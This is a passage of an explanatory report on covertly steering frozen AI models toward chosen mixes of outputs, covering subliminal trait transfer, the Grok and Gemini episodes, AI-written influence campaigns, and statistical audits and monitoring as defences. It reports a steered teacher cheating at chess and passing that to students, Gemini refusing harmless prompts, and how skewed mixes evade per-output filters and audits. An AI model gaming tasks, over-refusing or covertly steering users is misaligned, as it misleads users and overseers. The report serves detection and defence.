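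To test this, they dropped the instruction and added the vector directly to the frozen teacher's activations while it generated numbers. Students trained on the filtered numbers still acquired the trait. When they kept the instruction but removed the vector's direction from the activations, nearly all of the effect disappeared. They also tried 16 animals. Steering could not make the model prefer four of them, and the student did not acquire a preference for those four either. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) supports the explanation because part of the teacher's vector reappeared in the student at the layers where the researchers had applied it.

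These experiments show that steering a frozen model can change a later model. Most of the traits were harmless preferences, but Dubiński and colleagues found that more complicated ones can pass to a student too. One student's accuracy at counting letters rose from 27% to 60% after it trained on unrelated answers from a teacher that had learned the skill. In another test, they steered a teacher to cheat at a computer chess task and trained students on lists of numbers it wrote. The students tried to cheat in 58% of games, compared with 11% for the original model. In every case, the student fell short of its teacher.

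### How firm the conditions are

Later work has weakened but not overturned the rule about a shared base model. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) trained many students from small models with known histories. They counted how often a student preferred the teacher's animal more strongly than every control student did, and measured how large the gain was in those cases.

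| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among them, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights and order of data | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different architecture | 14% | 2.5 |

The effect can therefore occur without a shared base, but it is then typically small. Exceptions included a gain of 61 points between two models with different starting weights and data order. Tang and colleagues fine-tuned their teachers, so the figures may differ for a steered, frozen teacher.

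They also tested whether the overall mix of numbers carries the signal. For each teacher, they counted how often each number came first in its answers, then built new lists by drawing numbers at random with those frequencies. In one family of models, these lists kept 40% to 92% of the transfer, although no single number was suspicious and only the proportions carried the trait. In a second family, the lists kept 5% to 36%, and earlier tests on instruction-tuned models had found that similar changes removed most of the effect. Counting the numbers might expose some teachers, but it would miss any signal that depends on the numbers' order or context.

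The effect also depends heavily on how the student is trained, which the person steering the teacher may not control. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that the effect disappeared when they fine-tuned all of a model's weights instead of using LoRA. With LoRA, it was strongest at intermediate ranks, where rank limits how many independent directions the update can take. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, dispute that pattern. They chose the learning rate separately for each rank and found the strongest transfer at the lowest rank. With about 26,000 number lists, a student at that rank named the cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a fully fine-tuned student. Full fine-tuning needed far more data to show the effect. "Artifact" seems too strong a word, because Tang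 and colleagues observed the effect under full fine-tuning in a small model.

How often a student shows a trained preference also depends on the hidden instructions it is given during use. Nief and colleagues trained a student to prefer wolves while its standard hidden instructions were in place. When they tested it with the same instructions, 50% of its answers mentioned wolves. This fell to 20% with different instructions and 13% with none, not far above the untrained model's 9%.

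Someone using this route would need the student's developers to train on enough of the steered output, start from a closely related model, and use a training method that transmits the trait. A company that trains new versions of a model on text from earlier versions could meet the condition of closely related models unintentionally. An outsider who publishes steered text on the web would usually not know which model will be trained on it.

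## What has been observed in deployed services

None of the events examined here is a confirmed case of someone steering a frozen model toward a chosen mix of outputs to do harm. The evidence comes from company statements about DALL-E 2, Gemini and Grok, press coverage, and reports on influence operations that OpenAI and Anthropic published up to October 2026. This is far from a systematic search of news archives and incident databases, so such a case may exist elsewhere. Augusto Camargo's *The Invisible Editorial Layer*, which warns of this kind of steering, does not report a known case either. It stresses that its scenarios show what is technically feasible and are "not evidence of actual misconduct".

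Each documented event shares some features with steering toward a harmful mix. Operators have changed what their services produce for all users, and covert campaigns have used unmodified language models to write large numbers of ordinary-looking posts.

### Operators that changed their own services

OpenAI openly changed the mix of people in DALL-E 2's images. Its *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2*, which ForkLog dates to 18 July 2022, announced a technique meant to make images of people "more accurately reflect the diversity of the world's population". The technique applied when a prompt described a person, such as a firefighter, without specifying race or gender. Early users had flagged biased images during a preview that began in April, and their reports helped OpenAI develop and evaluate the change.

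In OpenAI's internal evaluation, users were 12 times as likely after the change to say that the pictures included people of diverse backgrounds. If that is a ratio of two percentages, the original percentage was at most about 8%. The announcement doesn't give either percentage, or the shares of men and women or of racial groups before and after, so readers can't calculate how much the mix of people in the pictures changed.

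Of the events here, this one comes closest to steering a mix of outputs, because OpenAI changed the output for a whole class of prompts to bring it closer to a target population. The choice of target mattered, since images of firefighters that matched the world's population would be about half female, while images that matched actual firefighters would be mostly male. OpenAI said only that the technique worked "at the system level", which suggests that the weights stayed the same but doesn't confirm it. The company set no end date and planned to keep improving the technique. OpenAI announced the change itself, so the episode doesn't show whether users would have noticed it otherwise.

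The image feature in Google's Gemini app produced results that embarrassed the company. Raghavan (2024), in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, explained that Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people when someone asked for, say, football players. The tuning did not account for prompts where a range made no sense, including historical ones. Over time, the model had also become overcautious and refused some harmless prompts.

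Gemini's image generation feature had been available for about three weeks when its historically inaccurate pictures went viral, according to Fox Business' *Google admits its Gemini AI 'got it wrong' following widely panned image*. Google stopped Gemini from generating images of people that same week, on 22 February 2024 according to Android Central's *Google explains what went wrong with Gemini's AI image generation*.

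People noticed the tuning because individual pictures were visibly wrong. Anyone who knows a little history can object to a historical scene with the wrong people in it. The same tuning also varied the people in ordinary pictures, such as one of someone walking a dog, where no single picture gave viewers a reason to object.

The episode is evidence that an operator can change which people appear in its images across many kinds of prompt, with consequences it did not foresee. It is weaker evidence that an operator can do this with a frozen model, because "tuned" could mean that Google retrained the model or that it changed something around the model. Raghavan says the app is separate from Google's underlying models and that its image feature was built on top of one of them, Imagen 2. That would fit a run-time change, but he doesn't confirm one.

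The cause is much clearer for Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. Gizmodo's *Elon Musk's xAI Says Unauthorized Modification Made Grok Spout White Genocide Conspiracy* quotes the company's statement that someone made an unauthorised change to the prompt for the Grok bot on the social network X at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025. The change directed Grok to give "a specific response on a political topic".

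Users noticed the same day, because Grok brought up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* gives the example of someone who had asked it to confirm a baseball player's salary. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) describes another case, in which Grok answered a question about a player's statistics and then discussed attacks on white farmers.

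The replies stopped within a few hours, and many were deleted. xAI gave an explanation late the next day, after ignoring reporters' questions for more than a day. According to a news story in the AI Incident Database, some users could apparently still trigger the same replies with a particular phrase.

The Grok episode is good evidence that one edit to hidden instructions can change what a service tells many people at once, even without the company's approval. It provides little evidence about control over the proportions of different answers, because the edit called for one specific response. If the edit had instead made Grok favour one side in 60% of its answers about South African politics and left every other subject alone, users asking about baseball would have seen nothing unusual to report. A plain instruction may also be a poor way to set such proportions, since GPT-4o gave the same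 answer every time when Jang and colleagues told it to split its answers 70/30.

Two months later, Grok began calling itself "MechaHitler", and xAI removed a directive. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, says in NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) that language models don't precisely understand their system prompts. Someone who wanted a subtle and stable shift would have reason to use a method other than the system prompt.

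After the May episode, xAI promised that employees would no longer be able to change the prompt without a review, as reported in Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. It also began publishing Grok's system prompts on GitHub, according to IT-Online. Both measures make it harder to add a hidden instruction, but neither would reveal a bonus added to certain tokens or a vector added to the activations, because these changes don't appear in the prompt.

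### Why the known cases are crude

In all three episodes, the public knows what changed mainly because the company explained it. Camargo proves that outputs alone can't show what was changed. An operator can turn the base model's probabilities $P$ into any distribution $Q$ over the tokens that $P$ allows by adding $\log(Q(w)/P(w))$ to the logit of each token $w$. A different model, trained to have the distribution $Q$ and served without adjustment, would produce the same outputs in the same proportions.

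Suppose a single token decides whether an answer about a regulation stresses consumer protection or compliance costs, and the base model is evenly split between the two. Adding 0.34 to one logit and subtracting 0.51 from the other changes the split to 70/30. An outsider who asks the question a thousand times will easily find the skew, but it could come from the training data, hidden instructions, retrieved documents or the adjusted logits.

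The proof covers only an outsider who sees nothing but outputs. Camargo notes that open weights, published policies or access to token probabilities can narrow down the possible causes. Without such access or an admission, a real case of steering would look like one more biased model. We should therefore expect few confirmed cases whether or not steering takes place, so their scarcity tells us little about how common steering is.

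Publicity also skews the record toward crude changes. Gemini's pictures and Grok's replies became news because single outputs were absurd. An operator that shifted its mix of outputs on one subject by ten or twenty percentage points would give journalists no such example. The known cases are therefore a poor guide to how quickly anyone would notice a careful change.

Subtle run-time changes are technically feasible. Camargo cites text watermarking as a precedent, in which the sampler slightly favours certain tokens so that software can later recognise the text as machine-made. He points to SynthID-Text, a system designed for large-scale use, as evidence that a service can adjust its token probabilities continuously without losing quality. A pseudorandom rule determines which tokens a watermark favours, so this is a precedent for the mechanism but not for a political or commercial slant.

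Users may not know which model is answering them. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes fraudulent resellers that offered cheap access to the company's model Claude, secretly passed the requests to a different model and collected customers' login details. This is a documented case of an intermediary changing what customers received without telling them, although the resellers swapped the model instead of steering it, and nothing indicates that they wanted a particular mix of outputs.

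### Campaigns made of ordinary posts

Influence operations are attempts to sway public opinion while hiding who is behind them. In some that OpenAI and Anthropic have exposed, many of the texts were unobjectionable individually, as they could be in a steered mix.

Anthropic describes a person in Kenya who had Claude write batches of exactly 50 tweets and told it to make them look like spontaneous comments from the public. Many of the tweets praised the energy minister for stopping a rise in electricity prices. A Kenyan citizen might write such a tweet, and there would be no reason for a content filter to block it. The tweets were deceptive because they made one person's output look like the views of many. The person also used this workflow to advertise shops.

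Anthropic found that account after OpenAI passed on a tip about suspected repeat offenders on its own platform. Another campaign was detected through the timing and similarity of its texts. On 11 September 2025, a network of supposedly independent news sites published almost identical articles about the conflict between Rwanda and the Democratic Republic of Congo within three minutes of each other. Shared hosting linked about 70 sites to a single Claude account, and Anthropic traced the operation to a French advertising agency. More than 250 fake accounts commented on the articles, most of them created in June and July 2025.

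That network published at least 8,913 articles. Anthropic considers the Congo a heavy focus of the operation, although only 318 of the articles, less than 4%, concerned it. The agency's software also rewrote the same news story in opposite political directions for different audiences. Someone who measured the slant of the whole network could have found it fairly balanced, because the opposing versions would partly cancel out. Detecting the slant would require measuring the articles for each audience separately.

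OpenAI has matched texts in a similar way. Help Net Security's *Fraudsters integrate ChatGPT into global scam campaigns* (2026) reproduces six tweets from six accounts, all from one batch of comments that a single ChatGPT account had generated. Each tweet would look independent to a reader who saw only one of them.

Other operators revealed themselves through what they told the model. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes accounts, probably in China, whose users posed as Americans and complained that data centres were driving up electricity bills. The comments appeared beside links to genuine news stories. But the users wrote their prompts in Chinese, hid their location, and had ChatGPT edit work reports that described their methods. A related group posted through X accounts that were all created in late 2025, had few followers and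 quoted the same post within hours of one another. OpenAI does not say which of these clues first drew its attention.

OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes how an investigation of AI-generated posts led to a bogus research institute. The posts only promoted the institute's articles, but 34 of the 36 articles that OpenAI checked were copied from elsewhere. One page called Germany's "traffic-light" coalition the "Svetofor coalition", using the Russian word for traffic light.

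Most of these clues concern timing, duplicated text, hosting, account histories and the operators' own paperwork, and have little to do with the meaning of any one post. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes the company's approach as focusing on patterns of behaviour "rather than isolated model interactions". This practice supports the argument that a filter that checks one output at a time will pass a campaign whose parts are all acceptable. Checks on single requests did help where the request itself was objectionable. For example, ChatGPT refused to write personal attacks on a Chinese dissident, and Claude refused to name real people in the Central African Republic as militants.

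None of these campaigns is known to have used distribution matching. The operators told the model what to write and asked for a lot of it. They had no reported target shares and didn't measure the mix and correct it. Fifty tweets that all praise the same minister are easier to recognise as a campaign than 35 that praise him mixed with 15 that complain.

The reports also do not show that large numbers of generated posts persuade many people. Researchers rate the reach of influence operations on the Breakout Scale, which runs from one to six. Anthropic put the Kenyan tweets in Category One, the lowest, and found that most of the content across its cases drew little or no genuine engagement. Anthropic may have caught some of the campaigns before they built an audience.

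The operation with the greatest reach relied mainly on older methods. On 8 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had banned accounts behind a Russian campaign in Latin America. It rated the campaign Category Five, the first operation it had rated that high. CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation* describes a front organisation whose local staff apparently did not know whom they worked for. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that much of what the organisation published was the staff's own research, not generated text.

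The Russian operators used ChatGPT mostly to write reports to their superiors, which helped expose them, according to KJZZ's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026). They claimed to have posed as an education authority in Peru and tricked schools into holding events that featured Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whose movement sided with the Nazis. News of one event reached Poland, where a member of the European Parliament suggested an entry ban on Bandera's supporters.

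An Iranian group, banned by OpenAI at the same time, placed nearly 100 articles in real publications under seven invented bylines. It also generated batches of political comments, which attracted little engagement, according to Business Today's *OpenAI bans Russian and Iranian accounts over AI powered fake news campaigns*. OpenAI concluded that false stories in established media had reached more people than fake social media accounts had.

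All of these groups had to find an audience for their texts, but an operator that steers its own chatbot or image generator already has users who request its outputs. The weak results of fake accounts are therefore little evidence that a steered service would have no effect. The operator would also not need fake accounts or simultaneous posts, so most of the clues that exposed these campaigns would be missing.

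Someone who runs a downloaded model can avoid scrutiny by AI companies, because those companies never receive the prompts. Tools that analyse a provider's usage in aggregate cover only the requests that pass through its servers. OpenAI points out that the strategy behind China's covert online operations emphasises running Chinese open-weight models on local machines. Social media platforms could still notice duplicated posts or linked accounts.

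## Defences that test many outputs together

A filter that judges each portrait separately does not correct a skewed mix, so a defence has to count across many portraits. A population test compares a collection of outputs with a reference and raises an alarm if the two differ by more than chance would plausibly produce. The statistics are old and fairly simple, but deciding what to compare and obtaining the right outputs are harder.

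A tester of the surgeon portraits first chooses an attribute to measure, such as the share of women, and a reference to compare it with. The reference can be the service's output from last month, the output of a published model that the tester runs, or a figure from a source such as a census. Comparing with last month's output will miss steering if the operator has steered the service since launch, while comparing with a census will raise an alarm even for an unsteered model if it was biased to begin with.

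The tester then collects outputs, using the same prompt and settings each time. If the tester instead used portraits that customers had requested, which would be easier, a rise in requests for "a female surgeon" would look like steering. Next, the tester computes a distance between the outputs and the reference, which for one attribute can be the difference in shares. Finally, the tester sets a threshold for the alarm. A low threshold gives more false alarms, and a high one reduces the test's power, which is the probability of an alarm when a shift of a given size has occurred.

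### How many outputs a test needs

Suppose the reference mix has 50% women and the tester worries only about a fall. The tester generates 13 portraits and raises an alarm if three or fewer show a woman. For a service that still draws women half the time, the probability of this is

$$\sum_{k=0}^{3}\binom{13}{k}\left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{13} = \frac{378}{8192} \approx 0.046$$

If the share of women has fallen to 10%, the probability of three or fewer women in 13 portraits is 0.966. Thirteen is the smallest number of portraits for which this exact binomial test keeps false alarms to 5% and reaches 95% power. With 12, the cut-off would have to drop to two women, and the power would be only 89%.

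For smaller shifts, the normal approximation gives the number of outputs:

$$n \approx \left(\frac{1.645\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)} + 1.645\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}}{p_0-p_1}\right)^2$$

Here $p_0$ is the reference share, $p_1$ is the shifted share, and 1.645 is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds 5% of the time. Detecting a fall from 50% to 40% takes about 265 portraits, a fall to 45% about 1,080, and a fall to 49% about 27,000. Halving the shift roughly quadruples the number needed. These figures treat the reference share as known. If the tester has to estimate it from an equally large sample, detecting the fall to 45% takes about 2,150 portraits in each sample.

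A tester with 265 portraits would therefore usually detect a shift of ten percentage points. An attacker who wants to stay undetected for long has to keep the shift small, which probably also reduces its effect on people.

### Testing continuously, and testing many attributes

A tester who runs a test with a 5% false-alarm rate every day will get about 18 false alarms a year from an unchanged service. Checking after every new portrait and stopping at the first suspicious count is worse, because a long enough run will produce a suspicious count by chance.

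Sequential tests allow repeated checking. In the version the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, the tester keeps a running score that starts at 1. For each portrait, the tester multiplies the score by the portrait's probability under the suspected mix divided by its probability under the reference mix. If the suspected mix is 10% women and the reference mix is 50%, the tester multiplies the score by 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 for a woman and by 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 for a man. The tester raises an alarm when the score reaches 19, which is 0.95/0.05, and clears the service when it falls to 1/19.

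The test raises an alarm after six portraits of men in a row and clears the service if the first two portraits show women. By Wald's approximation, it takes about seven portraits on average if the service is steered and about five if it isn't. For the fall to 45%, the average is about 530 portraits instead of 1,080.

Steering may also begin after a service has passed a test. A CUSUM chart, which E. S. Page published in 1954, adds up the logarithms of the same likelihood ratios but resets the total to zero whenever it would go negative, so months of ordinary output can't offset a later change. With an alarm threshold of 9.2, false alarms come at least 10,000 portraits apart on average, and the chart would detect a fall to 10% women after roughly 25 portraits.

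Testing many attributes creates a similar problem. With 20 unrelated attributes and a 5% false-alarm rate for each, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted rate by the number of tests, which gives 0.25% for each attribute. The same portraits can be used for all 20 tests, so the correction less than doubles the number needed. Detecting the fall to 10% takes 25 portraits instead of 13, and detecting the fall to 45% takes about 1,970 instead of 1,080.

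### What the counted attributes miss

Attribute classifiers make mistakes, which can mask a real shift or create a false one. If a classifier mislabels 10% of men and 10% of women, a fall in the share of women from 50% to 45% is measured as a fall from 50% to 46%, so the test needs about 1,690 portraits. Unequal error rates are a bigger problem. If the classifier mistakes 10% of women for men but never the reverse, a balanced mix is measured as 45% women, and a test on 1,080 portraits will raise a false alarm about 95% of the time. Running the same classifier on reference portraits removes most of this error, but a tester who compares outputs with a census has no reference portraits.

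Outputs can also pass a separate test for each attribute when the combinations of attributes have changed drastically. Suppose half of the surgeons a service generates are women and half are over 50, with all four combinations equally common. If someone steers the service so that every man is over 50 and no woman is, both shares stay at 50%, but the total variation distance over the four combinations is 0.5. Counting combinations would reveal the change, but ten yes-or-no attributes have 1,024 combinations. Testers may also overlook the attribute that matters, which is why Luan and colleagues worried about content that looks balanced only on the attributes people measure.

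Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares two collections of outputs without needing a list of attributes. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) uses it to test language models. The tester collects answers to the same prompts from a service and a reference model, then computes the MMD between the two collections. The similarity score used in the MMD counts the positions at which two texts have the same token, and it is zero for answers to different prompts.

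Two samples from the same model will also differ a little, so the tester needs to know how large a distance chance can produce. One way is to pool the answers, repeatedly split them at random into two groups, and compute the distance each time. If fewer than 5% of the random splits give a distance as large as the original one, the tester raises an alarm.

Gao and colleagues used 25 prompts, each a fragment of a Wikipedia article, and collected about ten answers per prompt from each of the two models being compared. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the test had a median power of 77.4% against models that they had watermarked or quantised (stored with less precise weights to save money). The result is encouraging because watermarking, which leaves the weights unchanged, is the closest of these changes to run-time steering. However, a watermark affects every subject, whereas steering for a particular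 purpose might affect only one.

The choice of similarity score affects which differences the test can detect. Mahdizadeh Sani and colleagues note that with some scores, the distance is zero only when two distributions are identical. The token-matching score lacks this guarantee, so it can miss some differences however many texts the tester collects. Scores with the guarantee may need far more data. MMD guidance uses the same distance to pull outputs toward a reference set, so steered outputs could be close to the tester's reference set if the attacker used the same set. This gives the tester a reason to keep part of it private.

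### Audits of models behind an interface

Many companies sell access to language models through interfaces that reveal little beyond the generated text. In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues applied their test to 31 endpoints, each a Llama model served by one of nine companies. They set the false-alarm rate at 1% and used a Bonferroni correction when combining results from up to three sets of prompts. Eleven endpoints differed from the weights that Meta had published. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Liang, a co-author, also co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed, but the paper states that the company did not know about the work before publication.

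In one example from the audit, the prompt was the beginning of a passage about a book of film interviews. Three continuations from Perplexity's endpoint all gave the same publisher and year, while those from the published model varied. A reader who saw only one of Perplexity's continuations would have no reason to suspect that the distribution had changed.

Other results for this kind of test are much weaker. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), a study of providers that secretly substitute a cheaper model, reports that the test's power stayed below 0.2 when smaller models were replaced with quantised versions. Power was usually close to 0.05, about the same as raising alarms at random 5% of the time. Differences in the software that runs a model also led to false results, so an auditor can't assume that every alarm reflects a decision by the operator.

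Some newer tests need far fewer outputs. *DiFR* (2025) describes a rank-based test in which the auditor takes one answer per prompt from the service and typically 100 from a local copy of the reference model. The auditor then ranks the service's answer among the local ones by its probability under the local model. If the two models match, the ranks from many prompts are evenly distributed.

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, send a service the single letter "x", request one token, and record the probabilities it reports for the most likely tokens. The probabilities vary slightly from call to call, so the method compares averages. Only 23% of the endpoints they could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, return these probabilities.

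Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, removed that requirement by searching for "border inputs", prompts for which the two most probable first tokens are practically tied. They set the sampler to take the most probable token each time, so rounding and other small variations make the answer switch between the two. Even a tiny change to the model can break the tie and make the answer always the same. With an exact tie, three answers to the same prompt would match by chance a quarter of the time, so the method uses five prompts with three answers each.

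The table gives the accuracy of the two newer tests as AUC, the probability that a changed model gets a higher score than an unchanged one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

| Test | What the auditor sees | Outputs per test | Reported accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMD test | Finished text | About 250 from each side | Median power 77.4% with 5% false alarms |
| Log-probability tracking | Probabilities of the first token | 10 from each side | AUC 0.92 |
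| Border inputs | First token only | 15, against 250 stored answers | AUC 0.90 |

Chauvin and co-workers have used both of their methods on live services. Using log probabilities, they checked 189 endpoints every hour over more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. They counted a change only if the score rose at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average, a very cautious threshold. Using border inputs, they queried 53 endpoints once a day for 23 days and found lasting changes in eight. A provider's public changelog confirmed one of the eight, a switch to an entirely different model. For most of the others, nobody outside the company knows what happened, so these field studies don't give a false-alarm rate.

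The 2025 method can detect a single step of fine-tuning, so these tests are more sensitive than the surgeon example might suggest. But both AUC figures come from a benchmark that contains only weight changes, which tend to affect a model's answers on every subject. A hidden instruction that applies to all requests would probably also change the reply to "x", but a policy that steers only answers about one country's politics might leave that reply unchanged.

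An auditor looking for steering therefore has to ask about the subject that someone might have steered. *The Invisible Editorial Layer* proposes asking an assistant many times to compare brand A with brand B, then B with A, and counting how often it recommends each. For political framing, an auditor could represent each answer numerically and measure which of two framings it is closer to. Camargo recommends varying the wording, language, location and account, because an operator could steer different users in different directions. The paper doesn't run any of these audits.

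Published audits of this kind focus on text. Gao and colleagues left image generators to future work, so the sample sizes given above for portraits come from statistical theory alone.

### Detection without attribution

An alarm shows that the served distribution differs from the reference, but not which part of the pipeline is responsible. The logit adjustment in *The Invisible Editorial Layer* can give a frozen model any distribution $Q$ over the tokens that its own distribution $P$ allows, because the served probability of each token $w$ becomes proportional to

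$$P(w)\,e^{\log(Q(w)/P(w))} = P(w)\,\frac{Q(w)}{P(w)} = Q(w)$$

Since $Q$ already sums to one, the service follows $Q$ exactly. If it does so at every position, it produces each text with the same probability as an unsteered model trained to have the distribution $Q$.

More data can help a tester detect a steered mix of outputs, but it can't help attribute that mix to training or to run-time steering. When the tester compares the steered mix with a reference, the two distributions differ, so each output multiplies Wald's running score by a number such as 0.2 or 1.8, and the evidence accumulates. When the tester compares "someone trained the model this way" with "someone steers it at run time", both explanations give each output the same probability. Every output then multiplies the score by exactly 1, so the score is still 1 after a million outputs.

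Other information can narrow down the causes. If a company claims to serve a published model, an auditor can run the published weights and compare the outputs. A difference would show that the company isn't serving those weights with the same settings and nothing added, but it could still come from quantising, hidden instructions or steering. Providers could explain the difference but may not want to. When Chauvin and colleagues asked several about suspected changes, two didn't reply and two said they couldn't share details. A more systematic approach is cryptographic attestation, which provides evidence of which software and weights produced an output.

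Detection is enough for many purposes. The operator controls the whole pipeline, so a customer who finds that 90% of the surgeons in the outputs are men can ask for a correction without knowing which layer caused the skew. The cause matters more when someone wants to assign blame or find out whether other services built on the same weights share the problem.

### What operators can see in their own traffic

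An operator can look for customers who misuse its model by analysing usage across accounts. In December 2024, Anthropic described a system for this called Clio (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024). A language model writes a short description of each conversation, leaving out private details. Software groups similar descriptions, and a model gives each group a title and summary that analysts can browse. Processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49. On 19,476 synthetic conversations with known topics, Clio recovered the right category 94% of the time.

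In one case, Clio grouped conversations from many accounts that all asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules. As McCain put it in Platformer's *How Claude uses AI to identify new threats*, "Generating keywords for your blog? That's fine." Staff investigated, concluded that the accounts were coordinated, and removed them. The investigators also found a network of accounts using the same complex prompt for sexual role-play, and a group reselling access to Claude.

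These cases are good evidence that looking across accounts can expose misuse that a filter checking one output at a time would pass. Clio points human reviewers to groups that look suspicious, and Anthropic doesn't penalise an account just because it falls in such a group. Clio isn't strictly a population test, because it has no reference distribution or set false-alarm rate. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that it can't prove that a kind of misuse is absent and is unsuited to rare events. In the published coordination cases, the clue was what users asked for, not the mix of outputs they received.

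Anthropic has since added hierarchical summarisation, which condenses a user's interactions in stages and flags possible harm for human review. It examines individual users in depth, while Clio gives a broad view of many users.

Spreading requests over many accounts makes both kinds of analysis harder. SecurityBrief UK reports that one network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once to collect Claude's answers as training material for other models, and mixed these requests with unrelated ones. If each account requests only four portraits, a 5% test can never flag any of them, because even four men in a row occur by chance one time in 16. Pooling the portraits of all customers dilutes the shift. If 1% of a service's surgeon portraits come from a set with 10% women and the rest are balanced, the overall share of women is 49.6%, and detecting the difference takes about 169,000 portraits.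 The operator therefore first has to work out which accounts belong together, from clues such as timing or shared prompts. Anthropic says it has built classifiers that look for coordinated activity across accounts.

Some customers also have legitimate reasons to want a skewed mix. A charity that encourages girls to study medicine may want only women surgeons, and a film set in 1900 may need almost none. Suppose that 500 of 10,000 customers want a skewed mix for good reasons and five for bad ones. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate and 95% power would flag about 955 customers, of whom about five would have bad reasons. An alarm can justify a closer look at a customer, but automatically blocking flagged accounts would mostly punish people who had done nothing wrong.

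### The price in privacy

Looking for misuse across accounts requires processing many people's conversations. For research on ordinary usage, Clio discards groups that contain too few accounts or conversations, and a model checks the summaries for private information. Anthropic turns off both protections when it uses Clio for safety, because staff need to trace misuse to particular accounts. It restricts access to those results to a small number of authorised people. The analysis excludes some customers, including trusted organisations whose contracts forbid data retention.

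Summaries can leak information even with the protections on. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) ran a local copy of Clio on synthetic medical conversations mixed with real chats. An attacker who could plant conversations in the data and knew a target's age, gender and one symptom recovered the target's medical history in up to 65% of cases. The language model used as a privacy check missed major leaks.

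Anthropic has since renamed the system Anthropic Insights, and in August 2026 it presented a pilot that lets outside researchers study usage data. Anthropic reported that external testers could not identify any user. Annamalai and colleagues object that the audit didn't consider an outsider who both plants conversations and reads the published summaries. They didn't attack the live system, so the 65% doesn't estimate the risk to Claude's users. It is still a good reason to doubt that instructions to a model are enough protection.

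*Urania* (2025) instead offers a formal privacy guarantee through differential privacy, which adds randomness so that the published results would be nearly as likely with or without any one person's data. This suits reports on what many people do, but it is a poor fit for enforcement because the operator needs to find the few accounts responsible.

None of these systems covers a downloaded model that someone runs privately. A social media platform or publisher could run a population test on the pictures or posts it receives, but it would first have to recognise which ones come from the same source.

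## Defences that limit access, constrain generation or verify what is served

Population tests reveal a shifted mix of outputs only after someone has generated and counted them. Other defences try to prevent steering, control what the generator produces, or prove which software produced an output. Four kinds of actor could steer a frozen model: the operator of a service, a customer, an intermediary that resells or repackages the service, and someone who runs a downloaded copy. Each controls a different part of the pipeline, so a defence that stops a customer may not stop the operator.

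### Limiting what customers can reach

Most of the precise steering methods need gradients, unfinished images, internal states or logits. An operator that returns only finished pictures or text withholds all of these from customers and intermediaries. Ordinary users lose nothing, but auditors can no longer use log-probability tracking, which needs token probabilities.

Customers can still choose among finished outputs. *Statistical attribute alignment for black-box generative AI via output post-processing* (Jiang, Austern and colleagues, 2026) gives a method that needs only repeated queries and a classifier. For a set of 100 portraits, the method first draws a list of 100 attributes from the target distribution, such as "man, man, woman" and so on. It then queries the model until it has enough portraits of each kind to fill the list. The user doesn't have to know how often the generator produces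 each attribute. Jiang and colleagues prove that, for large sets, no method that matches the target exactly without knowing those frequencies needs substantially fewer queries.

The method is intended for fairness and synthetic data, and was tested on three image generators and on GPT-5.5, a language model from OpenAI. It brought the mix of outputs closer to the target even where prompts that asked directly for an attribute had failed. Withholding a model's internals therefore makes steering harder for a customer but doesn't prevent it, at least for attributes that the model already produces fairly often.

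Steering a model by keeping only some of its outputs requires many draws, which providers can limit. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rates twenty ways of governing models in use, based on documents that four large providers had published by May 2026. All four limit how fast a customer can send requests. Anthropic's first tier allowed 50 requests a minute and its fourth allowed 4,000. At 50 a minute, a customer can collect 72,000 short texts a day, unless token limits reduce that number. Raising a feature from 1% to 50% of texts, at 50 draws for each text kept, would still leave 1,440 texts a day.

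A rate limit low enough to prevent this would also hamper researchers and businesses that generate text in bulk. People can also get around a limit by spreading their requests over many accounts, unless the operator checks who they are. Such checks intrude on privacy, and Ansari notes that Anthropic's policy allows for collecting identity documents and biometric data in defined circumstances. He considers rate limits adequate against some customers and only partly effective against others. Rate limits don't constrain an operator, which sets its own.

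A service that accepts reference sets can also screen them, for example by running an attribute classifier over the uploaded pictures. A set of 50 surgeons with only five women would stand out, but one with 20 would not, because a random draw of 50 portraits from a balanced collection includes 20 or fewer women about one time in ten. The operator also has to guess which attribute matters. Many honest customers upload a reference set because it is unusual, like the hospital that wants X-rays typical of its own equipment. The edited sketches of Meidler and colleagues would probably pass a visual check, since they look like ordinary line drawings. The case for screening rests on reasoning like this, without experimental evidence.

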